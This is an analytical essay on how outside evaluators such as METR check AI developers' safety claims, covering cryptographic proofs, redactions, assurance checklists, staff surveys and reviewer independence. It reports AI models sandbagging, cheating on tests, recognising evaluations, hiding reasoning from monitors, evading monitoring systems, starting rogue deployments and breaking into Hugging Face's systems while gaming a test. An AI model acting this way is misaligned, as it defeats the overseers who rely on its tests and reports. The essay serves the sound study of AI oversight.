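The imaginary developer's model answered 25 of 48 laboratory questions correctly. Suppose the developer ran the test in an enclave that nobody had tampered with and published the signed result. Readers would then know that a model with a certain hash scored 52% on questions with a certain hash, as marked by a certain program. The developer couldn't have invented the score, changed the questions afterwards or marked a few right answers as wrong.

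Customers can also check whether the developer tested the model that it sells. If the developer also serves customers from an enclave, the chip can sign the hash of the model answering them, and they can compare it with the hash in the test result. A human reviewer would normally have to take the developer's word for this.

But readers still don't know whether the test was relevant, because an enclave would also sign a score on 48 questions that had nothing to do with biological weapons. Someone who understands biological weapons has to read the questions and judge whether they measure anything worrying.

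The signature doesn't show that the elicitation was thorough either. The agreed program contains the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, and the enclave will run it correctly even if the prompts are weak. The developer could publish the program, but elicitation methods are among the details it wants to withhold. Similarly, a proof wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because its cars really did pass the laboratory test.

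The developer may also have left out worse results. Suppose the model's true success rate is 60%, the level at which the developer said it would start to worry. On 48 questions drawn at random from a larger bank, the model has about a one-in-six chance of scoring 52% or less. If the developer repeats the test ten times with fresh questions, the chance of at least one score that low is about 84%. The developer can then publish that score with a valid proof and leave out the other nine.

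Developers could make this harder by announcing in advance how many runs they will do, and by logging every run publicly, as Anthropic logs its hashes. But the log would cover only runs inside the enclave, so a developer could still rehearse elsewhere with similar questions until it finds a set-up that gives a low score, and then do one official run. Rehearsal is much less useful if the institute keeps its questions secret and chooses the prompts itself, but then readers have to trust the institute to have done this well.

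### How much the narrower claims are worth

Defenders can reply that a proof is useful even if it doesn't settle everything, because each claim that readers can check for themselves is one less that the developer or a reviewer could get wrong.

Suppose a reader's confidence in the 52% result depends on five claims: that the developer tested the released model, fixed the questions in advance, marked the answers correctly, chose relevant questions and made a serious effort at elicitation. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. Proving the first three would raise it to about 90%.

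If the reader gives the last two claims only a 50% chance each, the same proofs raise the total from 21% to 25%. So proofs help a lot when the main worry is fraud or carelessness with the numbers, but not much when the main worry is a weak test. The problems described so far were weak tests, such as Meta's cyberattack tests and Google DeepMind's single attempt at AI research tasks, and critics could point them out without accusing either company of inventing a score.

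The defenders have a better argument about access. A developer may refuse to let an outsider test an unreleased model because the outsider could leak it, and an institute may refuse to hand over its questions for the same reason. With an enclave, the institute can use its own questions and prompts to run a test that the developer would otherwise have run alone, and neither side has to reveal its material to the other. The technology could therefore lead to better tests, even though it can't be used to judge their quality.

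Cryptographic and hardware proofs could also free up reviewers' time. A biosecurity expert who doesn't have to re-mark answers or confirm which version of a model the developer used can spend that time judging whether the questions make sense. This works only if the expert can read the questions and publish an opinion of them, which the proofs can't guarantee.

Hashes are the only one of the three methods that developers could use for every redaction now. A reviewer who reads a redacted appendix could publish a hash of the text alongside the attestation. If a court or regulator obtained the appendix years later, it could check that this was the version the reviewer had read. This would prevent the developer from showing the reviewer a reassuring draft and filing a different one, or the reviewer from claiming to have seen a passage that wasn't there.

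## How much outside reviewers have been able to see and verify

Reviewers can judge only what a developer shows them, so the value of an attestation depends heavily on access. The best-documented reviews are all by METR, the nonprofit evaluator that has commented on Anthropic's redactions. Between August 2025 and May 2026, it published an evaluation of an OpenAI model and reviews of three Anthropic documents. METR described in some detail what each company had shown it, but said less about how it had checked the company's claims.

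### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5's reasoning model before OpenAI released it in August 2025. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that METR tentatively concluded the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, sabotage AI development, mislead researchers about its abilities, or keep itself running outside human control.

These conclusions rested partly on tests. METR estimated that GPT-5 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person two and a quarter hours, which seemed far short of what the dangers would require. But a tester who only sends a model tasks and reads the results can miss a lot. For example, OpenAI's training might have taught the model to hide an ability, or its staff might have had private tools that made the model much more capable. Even much longer testing might not have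 revealed those tools.

METR looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. An automated monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of it. People who read some of the model's reasoning noticed that it sometimes recognised it was being tested, and in one case correctly identified the test. METR thought that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation, though it doubted that current models could do so without leaving traces.

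To cover what its tests could not, METR asked OpenAI to complete an assurance checklist. OpenAI's system card lists three of METR's assumptions and summarises what the company said in support of each:

- **Training had not made the results misleading.** OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. It had also put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers.
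- **The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage.** OpenAI said METR's measurements fitted the trend it expected from the computing power used in training. It knew of no particular reason why the model's reasoning would be harder to monitor than METR assumed.
- **OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's.** OpenAI said it knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's main results, and of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that drastically improved performance.

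METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits the answers with increasing METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading. The answers also put OpenAI on record. A company that has denied having a powerful internal tool can't later say that nobody asked, as it could if it had kept quiet.

However, METR was relying on OpenAI's word for all of this. METR used a similar list for a successor model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and was assuming they were true. OpenAI also changed its assurance about elicitation. For GPT-5, it said it knew of no technique that drastically improved performance, but for the successor it said it had shared any such techniques with METR, which doesn't tell readers whether any exist.

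METR left some material out of its published GPT-5 report after OpenAI reviewed the text. Sato, a METR staff member, listed three omissions: details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR gave OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

The checklist wording would still have been useful to outsiders. "No direct training pressure" doesn't rule out indirect pressure, and a reader of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI's full answer addressed it. The distinction between direct and indirect pressure mattered in METR's next review, which was of a different company.

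The timing also limited METR's review. METR pointed out that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would have passed by the time it received access, because a model can cause harm inside the company or be stolen before release. Its checks could still help the public decide whether to believe OpenAI's account.

### What METR received from Anthropic in 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assesses sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report describes itself as practice for more demanding reports that company policy may require later. It concludes that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not completely negligible.

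The report's case rested on three main claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. The report also examined nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

METR began its official review on 20 August and published it about ten weeks later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what it received:

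- the full report, alongside the version with Anthropic's planned redactions
- an unredacted draft of a review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team
- sample data from the alignment tests that Anthropic had run for its Claude 4 system card
- the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 had not passed a company threshold for autonomy

METR's staff could also ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel. Anthropic let METR's staff talk to Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested an early version of Opus 4.

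METR had both the full and public versions of the report, so it could compare them and look for unmarked cuts. It found none, and said publicly that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. No public scorecard can make this comparison. However, the comparison could not reveal a problem that Anthropic had left out of both versions.

### Four tests for redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions using four criteria, which are the most developed method so far for reviewing withheld text:

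1. **Scope** concerns what kind of material is missing and how much. METR described the redactions as relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the status of some internal research.
2. **Justification** is whether the reviewer agrees with the developer's stated reasons. METR agreed that the redacted text fell under Anthropic's two grounds, misuse risk and commercial sensitivity, though the only harm it spelled out was that disclosure could help competitors.
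3. **Balance** is whether the redactions strike a reasonable compromise between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. METR thought they did, and that publishing the text would have brought little or no benefit to transparency or safety.
4. **Materiality** is whether any redaction matters to the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report.

On the fourth test, two pieces of withheld information stood out: how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. Both mattered to the conclusion because Anthropic argued partly that earlier models had been in use without disaster and that the newer ones were only somewhat more capable. If Opus 4 had been far more capable than Sonnet 3.7, the older model's safe record would be much less reassuring.

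METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information for the public. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. It did not publish the estimate itself. METR considered that appropriate and said that these were the only redactions material to its assessment.

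So readers found out who had seen the evidence, but not what it was. Withholding it would have been fair if METR had confirmed the estimate, but METR couldn't. Anthropic first gave METR a little information about the method. It later told METR how it had estimated the gains from better algorithms, and whether Opus 4's final score on a coding test was consistent with its progress early in one stage of training. METR still couldn't directly verify the figures, which were among the few redactions it thought important, and had to take them largely on trust.

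### Ten assumptions and one interview

METR also gave Anthropic an assurance checklist, this time with ten assumptions, and published the whole list. METR asked, for example, whether Anthropic had done anything to silently reduce the model's abilities in risky areas, whether anyone had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and whether some of its abilities could only be reached with tools METR didn't know about. METR also included a catch-all question about whether researchers knew anything else essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

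METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers or say which assumptions the company had confirmed. Readers know only what METR asked and that Anthropic replied to every question. Critics can use this to check whether METR overlooked an obvious question, but they learn little about the model.

METR tried to check the answers by asking Anthropic to let its employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers and compare what they said with the answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat, and METR could contact those volunteers and other staff privately.

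By the time the review came out, METR had managed to interview one person and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This is only slightly reassuring. If one in ten knowledgeable employees would reveal a particular mistake in the checklist, one interview would have a 10% chance of catching it, and ten interviews would have a 65% chance. People who volunteer to talk to a reviewer may also be more or less likely than others to reveal a mistake.

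METR followed up in writing or in calls on five subjects, including the accuracy of the automated monitors that watch how staff use the model. Anthropic shared evidence about the monitors. METR considered testing them with its own collection of transcripts of AI misbehaviour, but decided after talking to Anthropic's researchers that the behaviours were too different for the test to reveal much. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic, the company under review, said that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage.

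### How "negligible" became "may not have been negligible"

One checklist answer turned out to be wrong. Anthropic initially told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible.

The mistake affected one of the main supports of Anthropic's case. People who monitor a model often read its reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop having them, or it may just learn to stop writing them down. In the second case, reasoning that looks harmless would be poor evidence of the model's intentions, and Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning would be weaker.

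Anthropic revised several sections of its report, blaming internal miscommunications that became clear only when METR asked. Bowman and colleagues add that working with METR and the internal review team supported changes to model training intended to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

This is probably the best evidence that outside review of private information can work. The error concerned training details that the public could not have examined, and it made the model look safer than the evidence justified. It would have been published in the report if nobody had asked a follow-up question. Defenders of the strict view, who would give no credit for evidence the public can't check, have to explain how scorecards would have found the error.

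The episode also shows how much METR depended on Anthropic. METR learned of the problem from Anthropic's staff, not from training logs. The staff had rechecked their first answer and reported a result that weakened their own case. A less careful or dishonest company could have repeated its first answer, and one interview probably wouldn't have exposed the error.

METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It had three "significant" disagreements and nine minor ones, down from six and seventeen in an earlier draft. The most important disagreement was that Opus 4 might carry out simple misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down, and so evade both the monitors and the alignment tests. METR said this slightly reduced its confidence but did not amount to a significant risk.

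### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic sent METR its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. METR could read the report's five redacted passages, and it sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. By then METR had asked more than two dozen questions and read a draft of Anthropic's internal review. METR's description of the process doesn't mention an assurance checklist or interviews with staff, so the review seems to have been less thorough than the pilot on those points.

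METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* applies the same four tests. Anthropic had footnoted each redaction with its reason. Four were for "intellectual property protection", and METR accepted those labels, though it noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. The fifth was for "public safety reasons", which METR thought should have been "public safety and operational security reasons". METR believed that disclosing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought the company could have released some information from one of them with little harm.

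The passages turned out not to matter much, as METR said they had no large influence on its conclusions. Anthropic's private answers to its questions had a more visible effect:

- METR had a significant complaint about whether Anthropic's training tasks might reward power-seeking. Anthropic shared more results from an automated scan of those tasks, and METR reduced the complaint to a minor one. It also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, though people at Anthropic had done a basic check that these looked no worse than the rest.
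- Opus 4.6 had become more willing to help with AI safety research than earlier models, and METR wanted to know why. Anthropic told it something about the cause, and METR dropped the complaint. The public still doesn't know the cause.
- Anthropic disclosed that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably did worse than the published score. This slightly reduced METR's worry about the model. It also made METR slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had caught.

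In all, METR dropped three complaints because of private answers and marked each "resolved by private correspondence". The labels are useful because they show readers where private information changed METR's mind. But METR says it did not review whether Anthropic should have published that information. The public therefore has a careful judgement of five marked redactions that hardly affected the result, but not of the unmarked omissions that did affect it.

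METR also found its own evidence of cheating while measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could handle. The model cheated in 19 runs, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though METR's methods for detecting cheating were not identical for the two models. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some of the misbehaviour METR knew about, so METR wondered what else the assessment had missed.

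METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. But it marked itself "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. The model might recognise artificial test scenarios and behave better in them. METR also said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

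Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed that version too. The second edition of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* drops two significant issues and six minor ones, and METR's view of one main claim moves from "mostly agree" to "agree". METR recommends reading its review of the February version because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. Because both editions are public, outsiders can see which criticisms led to changes, whereas readers of the pilot review had only the totals.

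### A survey of 16 employees

In May 2026, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems automating research. Anthropic claimed that the risk of Opus 4.6 or any of Anthropic's weaker models causing a catastrophe in this way was very low. Its models had already maxed out most of its tests in this area, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6, given modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months.

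Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR received the questionnaire, and according to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%, which is a serious weakness in evidence for a claim that the risk is very low.

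The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read at the top that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher safety tier, and the crucial question was in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR had another reason for doubt because its earlier research on software developers had found that people judge AI's effect on their own work poorly.

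Five of the 16 people at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify, but did not message those who had given reassuring answers, and then counted all five as negative. The system card mentioned these follow-ups, but only METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic believed that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR pointed out that not answering is different from answering no. An accurate summary would say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one didn't answer. METR saw no reason to think that the messages had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them.

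METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. It found no other significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence and reported that the published summaries were generally consistent with the private information it had received.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". If it had relied on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research.

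Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in this section, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the supporting material private. Yet the argument relied heavily on that material, which included the survey, internal test suites and records of how fast the company's research was moving. A staff questionnaire seems unlikely to help an attacker. If Anthropic had published the questions, any competent social scientist could have spotted the problem with the "<50%" option.

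### The four reviews compared

| | GPT-5, August 2025 | Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Automated research section, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private material METR saw | Checklist answers; the model's reasoning in some tests | Full report, internal review, sample test data, internal evidence on autonomy, checklist answers | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, monitoring results, internal review |
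| How it checked the developer's claims | Its own tests of the model | Follow-up questions on five subjects; one employee interview | Follow-up questions; its own tests of the model | Comparison of published summaries with private material; its own tests of the model |
| What the public could not see | Checklist details, longer reasoning extracts, context on an interim report | Marked passages on training, data filtering, model differences and research | Five marked passages; unmarked private answers | No redactions put forward for comment, but much unpublished evidence |
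| View of the withholding | No effect on conclusions or tone | Justified on balance and correctly marked; two items material | Appropriate, with one label too narrow; private answers not assessed | Not assessed |
| Verdict | The dangers tested for are unlikely | Agrees that the risk is very low | Agrees, but finds several supporting arguments weak | Agrees, but finds the evidence presented inadequate |

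METR confirmed every time that it had received private material, judged the redactions in both sabotage reports, and gave its own opinion of every conclusion. It was least able to verify that the hidden evidence was as described. For that, it mostly compared Anthropic's public and private statements, which is how it found the miscounted answer. It seldom had raw records that would show whether the private statements were right.

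None of the four covers biological or chemical weapons, where the security case for withholding details is strongest. In the May review, METR didn't look closely at Anthropic's assumption that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before other sciences, because METR lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. A developer that withholds a pathogen protocol would need a different reviewer, and there is no comparably detailed public account of what such a reviewer has been able to see.

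### How far an endorsement should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks a developer's safety claim is 80% likely to be true, and a reviewer who has seen the withheld evidence endorses it. If the reviewer endorses 95% of true claims, how much the endorsement should raise the reader's confidence depends on how often the reviewer also endorses false ones.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims like this one, 800 are true and 200 are false. The reviewer endorses 760 of the true claims. If it also endorses 30% of the false ones, that adds 60, so 760 of the 820 endorsed claims are true, and an endorsement should raise the reader's belief from 80% to about 93%. If it endorses 80% of the false ones, that adds 160, so 760 of the 920 endorsed claims are true, and belief should rise only to about 83%.

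In general, if *f* is the share of false claims that the reviewer endorses, the reader's new belief is

0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × *f*).

If a reader thought a claim was 80% likely to be true, an endorsement from a reviewer that endorsed 95% of false claims and 95% of true ones would leave that estimate at 80%, however distinguished the reviewer's staff were.

A refusal to endorse can be much more informative. The stricter reviewer refuses to endorse 40 true claims and 140 false ones, so its refusal should lower a reader's confidence in a claim to about 22%. The more lenient reviewer refuses 40 of each, so its refusal leaves that confidence at 50%. These figures assume that the public hears about refusals.

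Reviewers with more access can catch more false claims, which lowers *f*. Suppose half of the false claims result from bad reasoning about correct facts, and the other half from a wrong fact. A skilled reviewer who reads the developer's documents might endorse only 20% of the claims with bad reasoning but 90% of those with a wrong fact, since a wrong fact can look plausible in the documents. That makes *f* 55%, and an endorsement raises belief in a claim to about 87%. If the reviewer can also inspect raw records and interview enough staff to cut the 90% to 40%, *f* falls to 30% and belief rises to 93%.

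METR's reviews up to May 2026 look closer to the documents-only case. METR was good at finding weak arguments, as with the survey. It caught one wrong fact about training and one miscounted answer, both times through information Anthropic provided after METR had started asking questions. Nobody can calculate METR's actual rate of false endorsements. It agreed with the main conclusion of all three Anthropic documents, but all three may well have been true, and agreeing with true conclusions doesn't show how it handles false ones. METR also published judgments of "uncertain" and "inadequate", which are better evidence that it doesn't endorse everything.

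Readers also risk counting the same evidence twice. Someone might start at 80% partly because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without anything terrible happening. METR's agreement in March and May rested partly on the same observation, so it should raise that person's estimate by less than the calculated amount.

### Deeper access since the summer

METR has said that this kind of access won't be enough as models improve. For the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR reports of incidents inside the company and updated answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four developers. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly visible ways, and found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. If a future model misbehaves less visibly,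 METR (2026) writes, an evaluation before release can't establish whether the model has improved or has only learned to evade monitoring, since this "requires deep access to internal systems".

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools roughly equal to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

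Two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, both outside that arrangement, show how much access can still vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic also supplied extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published sixteen days later. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the wider investigation behind METR's review drew on about 11 weeks of access to that data and on interviews with employees.

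METR published both reviews on its website under almost identical titles. The second should carry considerably more weight on whether Anthropic's nonpublic information is accurate, because METR had seen some of the underlying data and didn't rely only on Anthropic's description.

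## Whether reviewers are free to report what they find

The public benefits only from what a reviewer can publish, however much the reviewer sees inside a company. What the reviewer can publish depends on who chose it, who pays it, who can change its text, and whether the company can withdraw after seeing a bad result. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the best case to study because METR described the terms it accepted and admitted their weaknesses.

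The report examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment" in February and March 2026. METR uses the term for a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop. It published this unflattering conclusion with the four companies' names attached.

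### From private reports to a public one

In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) had planned to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The first round had four stages:

1. **Information gathering.** Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing.
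2. **Private reports.** METR wrote a separate report for each company.
3. **Company approval.** Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could remove details or make them anonymous.
4. **Public report.** METR wrote the industry-wide report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It corrected some minor points and added some information in response to their comments.

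The companies had no right to approve the final text. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, because earlier agreements had required it to submit certain reports for approval. But companies still controlled much of the evidence through the third stage, so even if METR published a harsh conclusion, a company could hold back the facts that would have convinced a sceptical reader.

METR also restrained itself. It acknowledges that its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and dropped some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main assessment.

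Dropping a poorly supported claim about a side issue is good editing, provided that flattering claims meet the same standard. The lack of comparisons between companies is probably a bigger loss for readers. If three companies monitor their agents well and one does it badly, an industry-wide verdict gives the careless company little reason to improve.

### Leaving without being named

Any participating company could have silently left the pilot at any point before approving the release of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before asking for that approval, so a company could have read METR's findings about itself and then withdrawn. METR acknowledges that a company could have done this for any reason.

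Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. The developer xAI, for example, has given METR access to models for other work but isn't among the four companies named. It may have declined, or METR may never have asked. If it had joined and then withdrawn, the public would have seen the same four names.

Suppose METR carries out 100 company assessments and finds a serious problem in 20 of them. Companies withdraw silently from 10 of those 20, and from 5 of the other 80 for innocent reasons such as a lack of staff time. METR then publishes 85 assessments, of which 10 report a serious problem. Readers would conclude that about 12% of assessments found a serious problem, when 20% did.

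If METR could name the companies that withdrew, readers would see 15 withdrawals, two-thirds of which would hide a serious problem. Readers would soon learn to treat a withdrawal as a bad sign, which would give companies a reason to stay. The option to withdraw also affects published assessments, because a reviewer who fears losing a participant may soften its draft.

Repeating the exercise should help with this. METR lists a second one for August to October 2026, and only a handful of companies build models at this level. If a company appears in one round but not the next, journalists can ask why.

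### How to read the redaction statement

The Frontier Risk Report opens with a useful sentence about its redactions, and nearly every phrase in it limits what METR is vouching for.

- **"Except where explicitly noted in the report"** means that some important redactions may exist. A reader has to look for the notes before relying on the rest of the sentence.
- **"no additional redacted information"** covers only what METR received and a company then removed. If a company never mentioned an incident to METR, the sentence could still be true.
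- **"important to our conclusions"** makes METR the judge of importance. METR says it noted redactions only if it considered them "highly relevant" to its conclusions about risk, and it calls this a subjective decision. Companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and it did not note those cuts.
- **"from any of the participating companies"** excludes any company that withdrew.

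The conclusions are also about the industry as a whole, so a redaction could hide a serious weakness at one company and still make little difference to the conclusion about whether agents across four companies could start a rogue deployment. The sentence would reassure a reader interested in the overall risk, but not a customer choosing between two of the companies.

Within those limits, METR is giving a real assurance. It had read the private material, and it told the public that, apart from the redactions it noted, the cuts hid nothing important to its findings. If a leaked document later showed otherwise, METR would have to explain itself. A company's own promise that its redactions don't matter is worth less, since the company benefits if readers believe it.

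### Who chooses and who pays

METR does not accept compensation from companies for its risk assessments and model evaluations, but they give it free access to models and free tokens, the units in which they normally charge for use. Donors fund METR, which reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

This removes the simplest conflict of interest, in which a reviewer goes easy on a client to keep a fee. However, METR can still lose access to unreleased models, which donors can't replace. A financial auditor who falls out with one client can find another among thousands of companies, but METR has perhaps half a dozen important developers to study.

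Other reviewers have business ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund this work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

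That arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out any that hold Anthropic equity. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that they should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it has a business relationship to protect.

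Anthropic also chooses its reviewers when its own rules call for a review. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, it appoints experts without major conflicts of interest and shows them a risk report with few or no redactions. The policy requires this outside review only in certain circumstances, and Anthropic has a large say in when the requirement applies because it assesses its own models' capabilities. When it introduced the third version of the policy in February 2026, it said that its models didn't yet meet the conditions and that it was running pilots in preparation.

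### Edits that METR could and could not mention

Publication review can change a reviewer's text even when the reviewer keeps its conclusions. In 2025, METR advised OpenAI on experiments for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, and wanted to tell readers how OpenAI had responded to its recommendations. One was that OpenAI set clearer criteria for its danger thresholds. To show what had changed, METR compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft.

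OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove the comparison. METR (2025) complied and disclosed in a footnote that it had made this "one material edit". The comparison seems unlikely to have helped an attacker. But readers know from the footnote what sort of evidence was removed and whose decision it was.

METR accepted stricter terms the following summer. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They worked with OpenAI's internal code and found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary,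 that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

METR's terms did not improve steadily. In May it could publish an industry report without approval, but in October it published a summary whose cuts it couldn't point out. Secrecy was easier to justify in October, because a misbehaving agent could use a detailed account of how to avoid OpenAI's monitors. That risk is a good reason to cut the details, but it doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't say that something had been cut.

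The public also had to trust OpenAI's claim that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its working safeguards. OpenAI told the evaluators this, but they had not checked the fixes.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher investigated and published their findings on 26 August. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first allowed the investigators two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

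The investigators couldn't read everything in six days. They acknowledged that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers and worse at judgement. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A company can therefore limit what a reviewer reports by allowing too little time, even if it doesn't edit the text.

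OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the three had broken company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

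Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, the dismissals may discourage people from speaking. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to talk and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to third parties. In METR's first review of Anthropic, the most important correction came from staff who rechecked an answer after METR questioned it. Employees who think they could lose their jobs over a frank answer are less likely to do that.

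### What Anthropic's embedded evaluators can publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September 2026 to bring outside evaluators into the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies then sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

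The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October are the most generous any developer has given METR. Anthropic can't veto what METR's six embedded employees publish about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories the two sides agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

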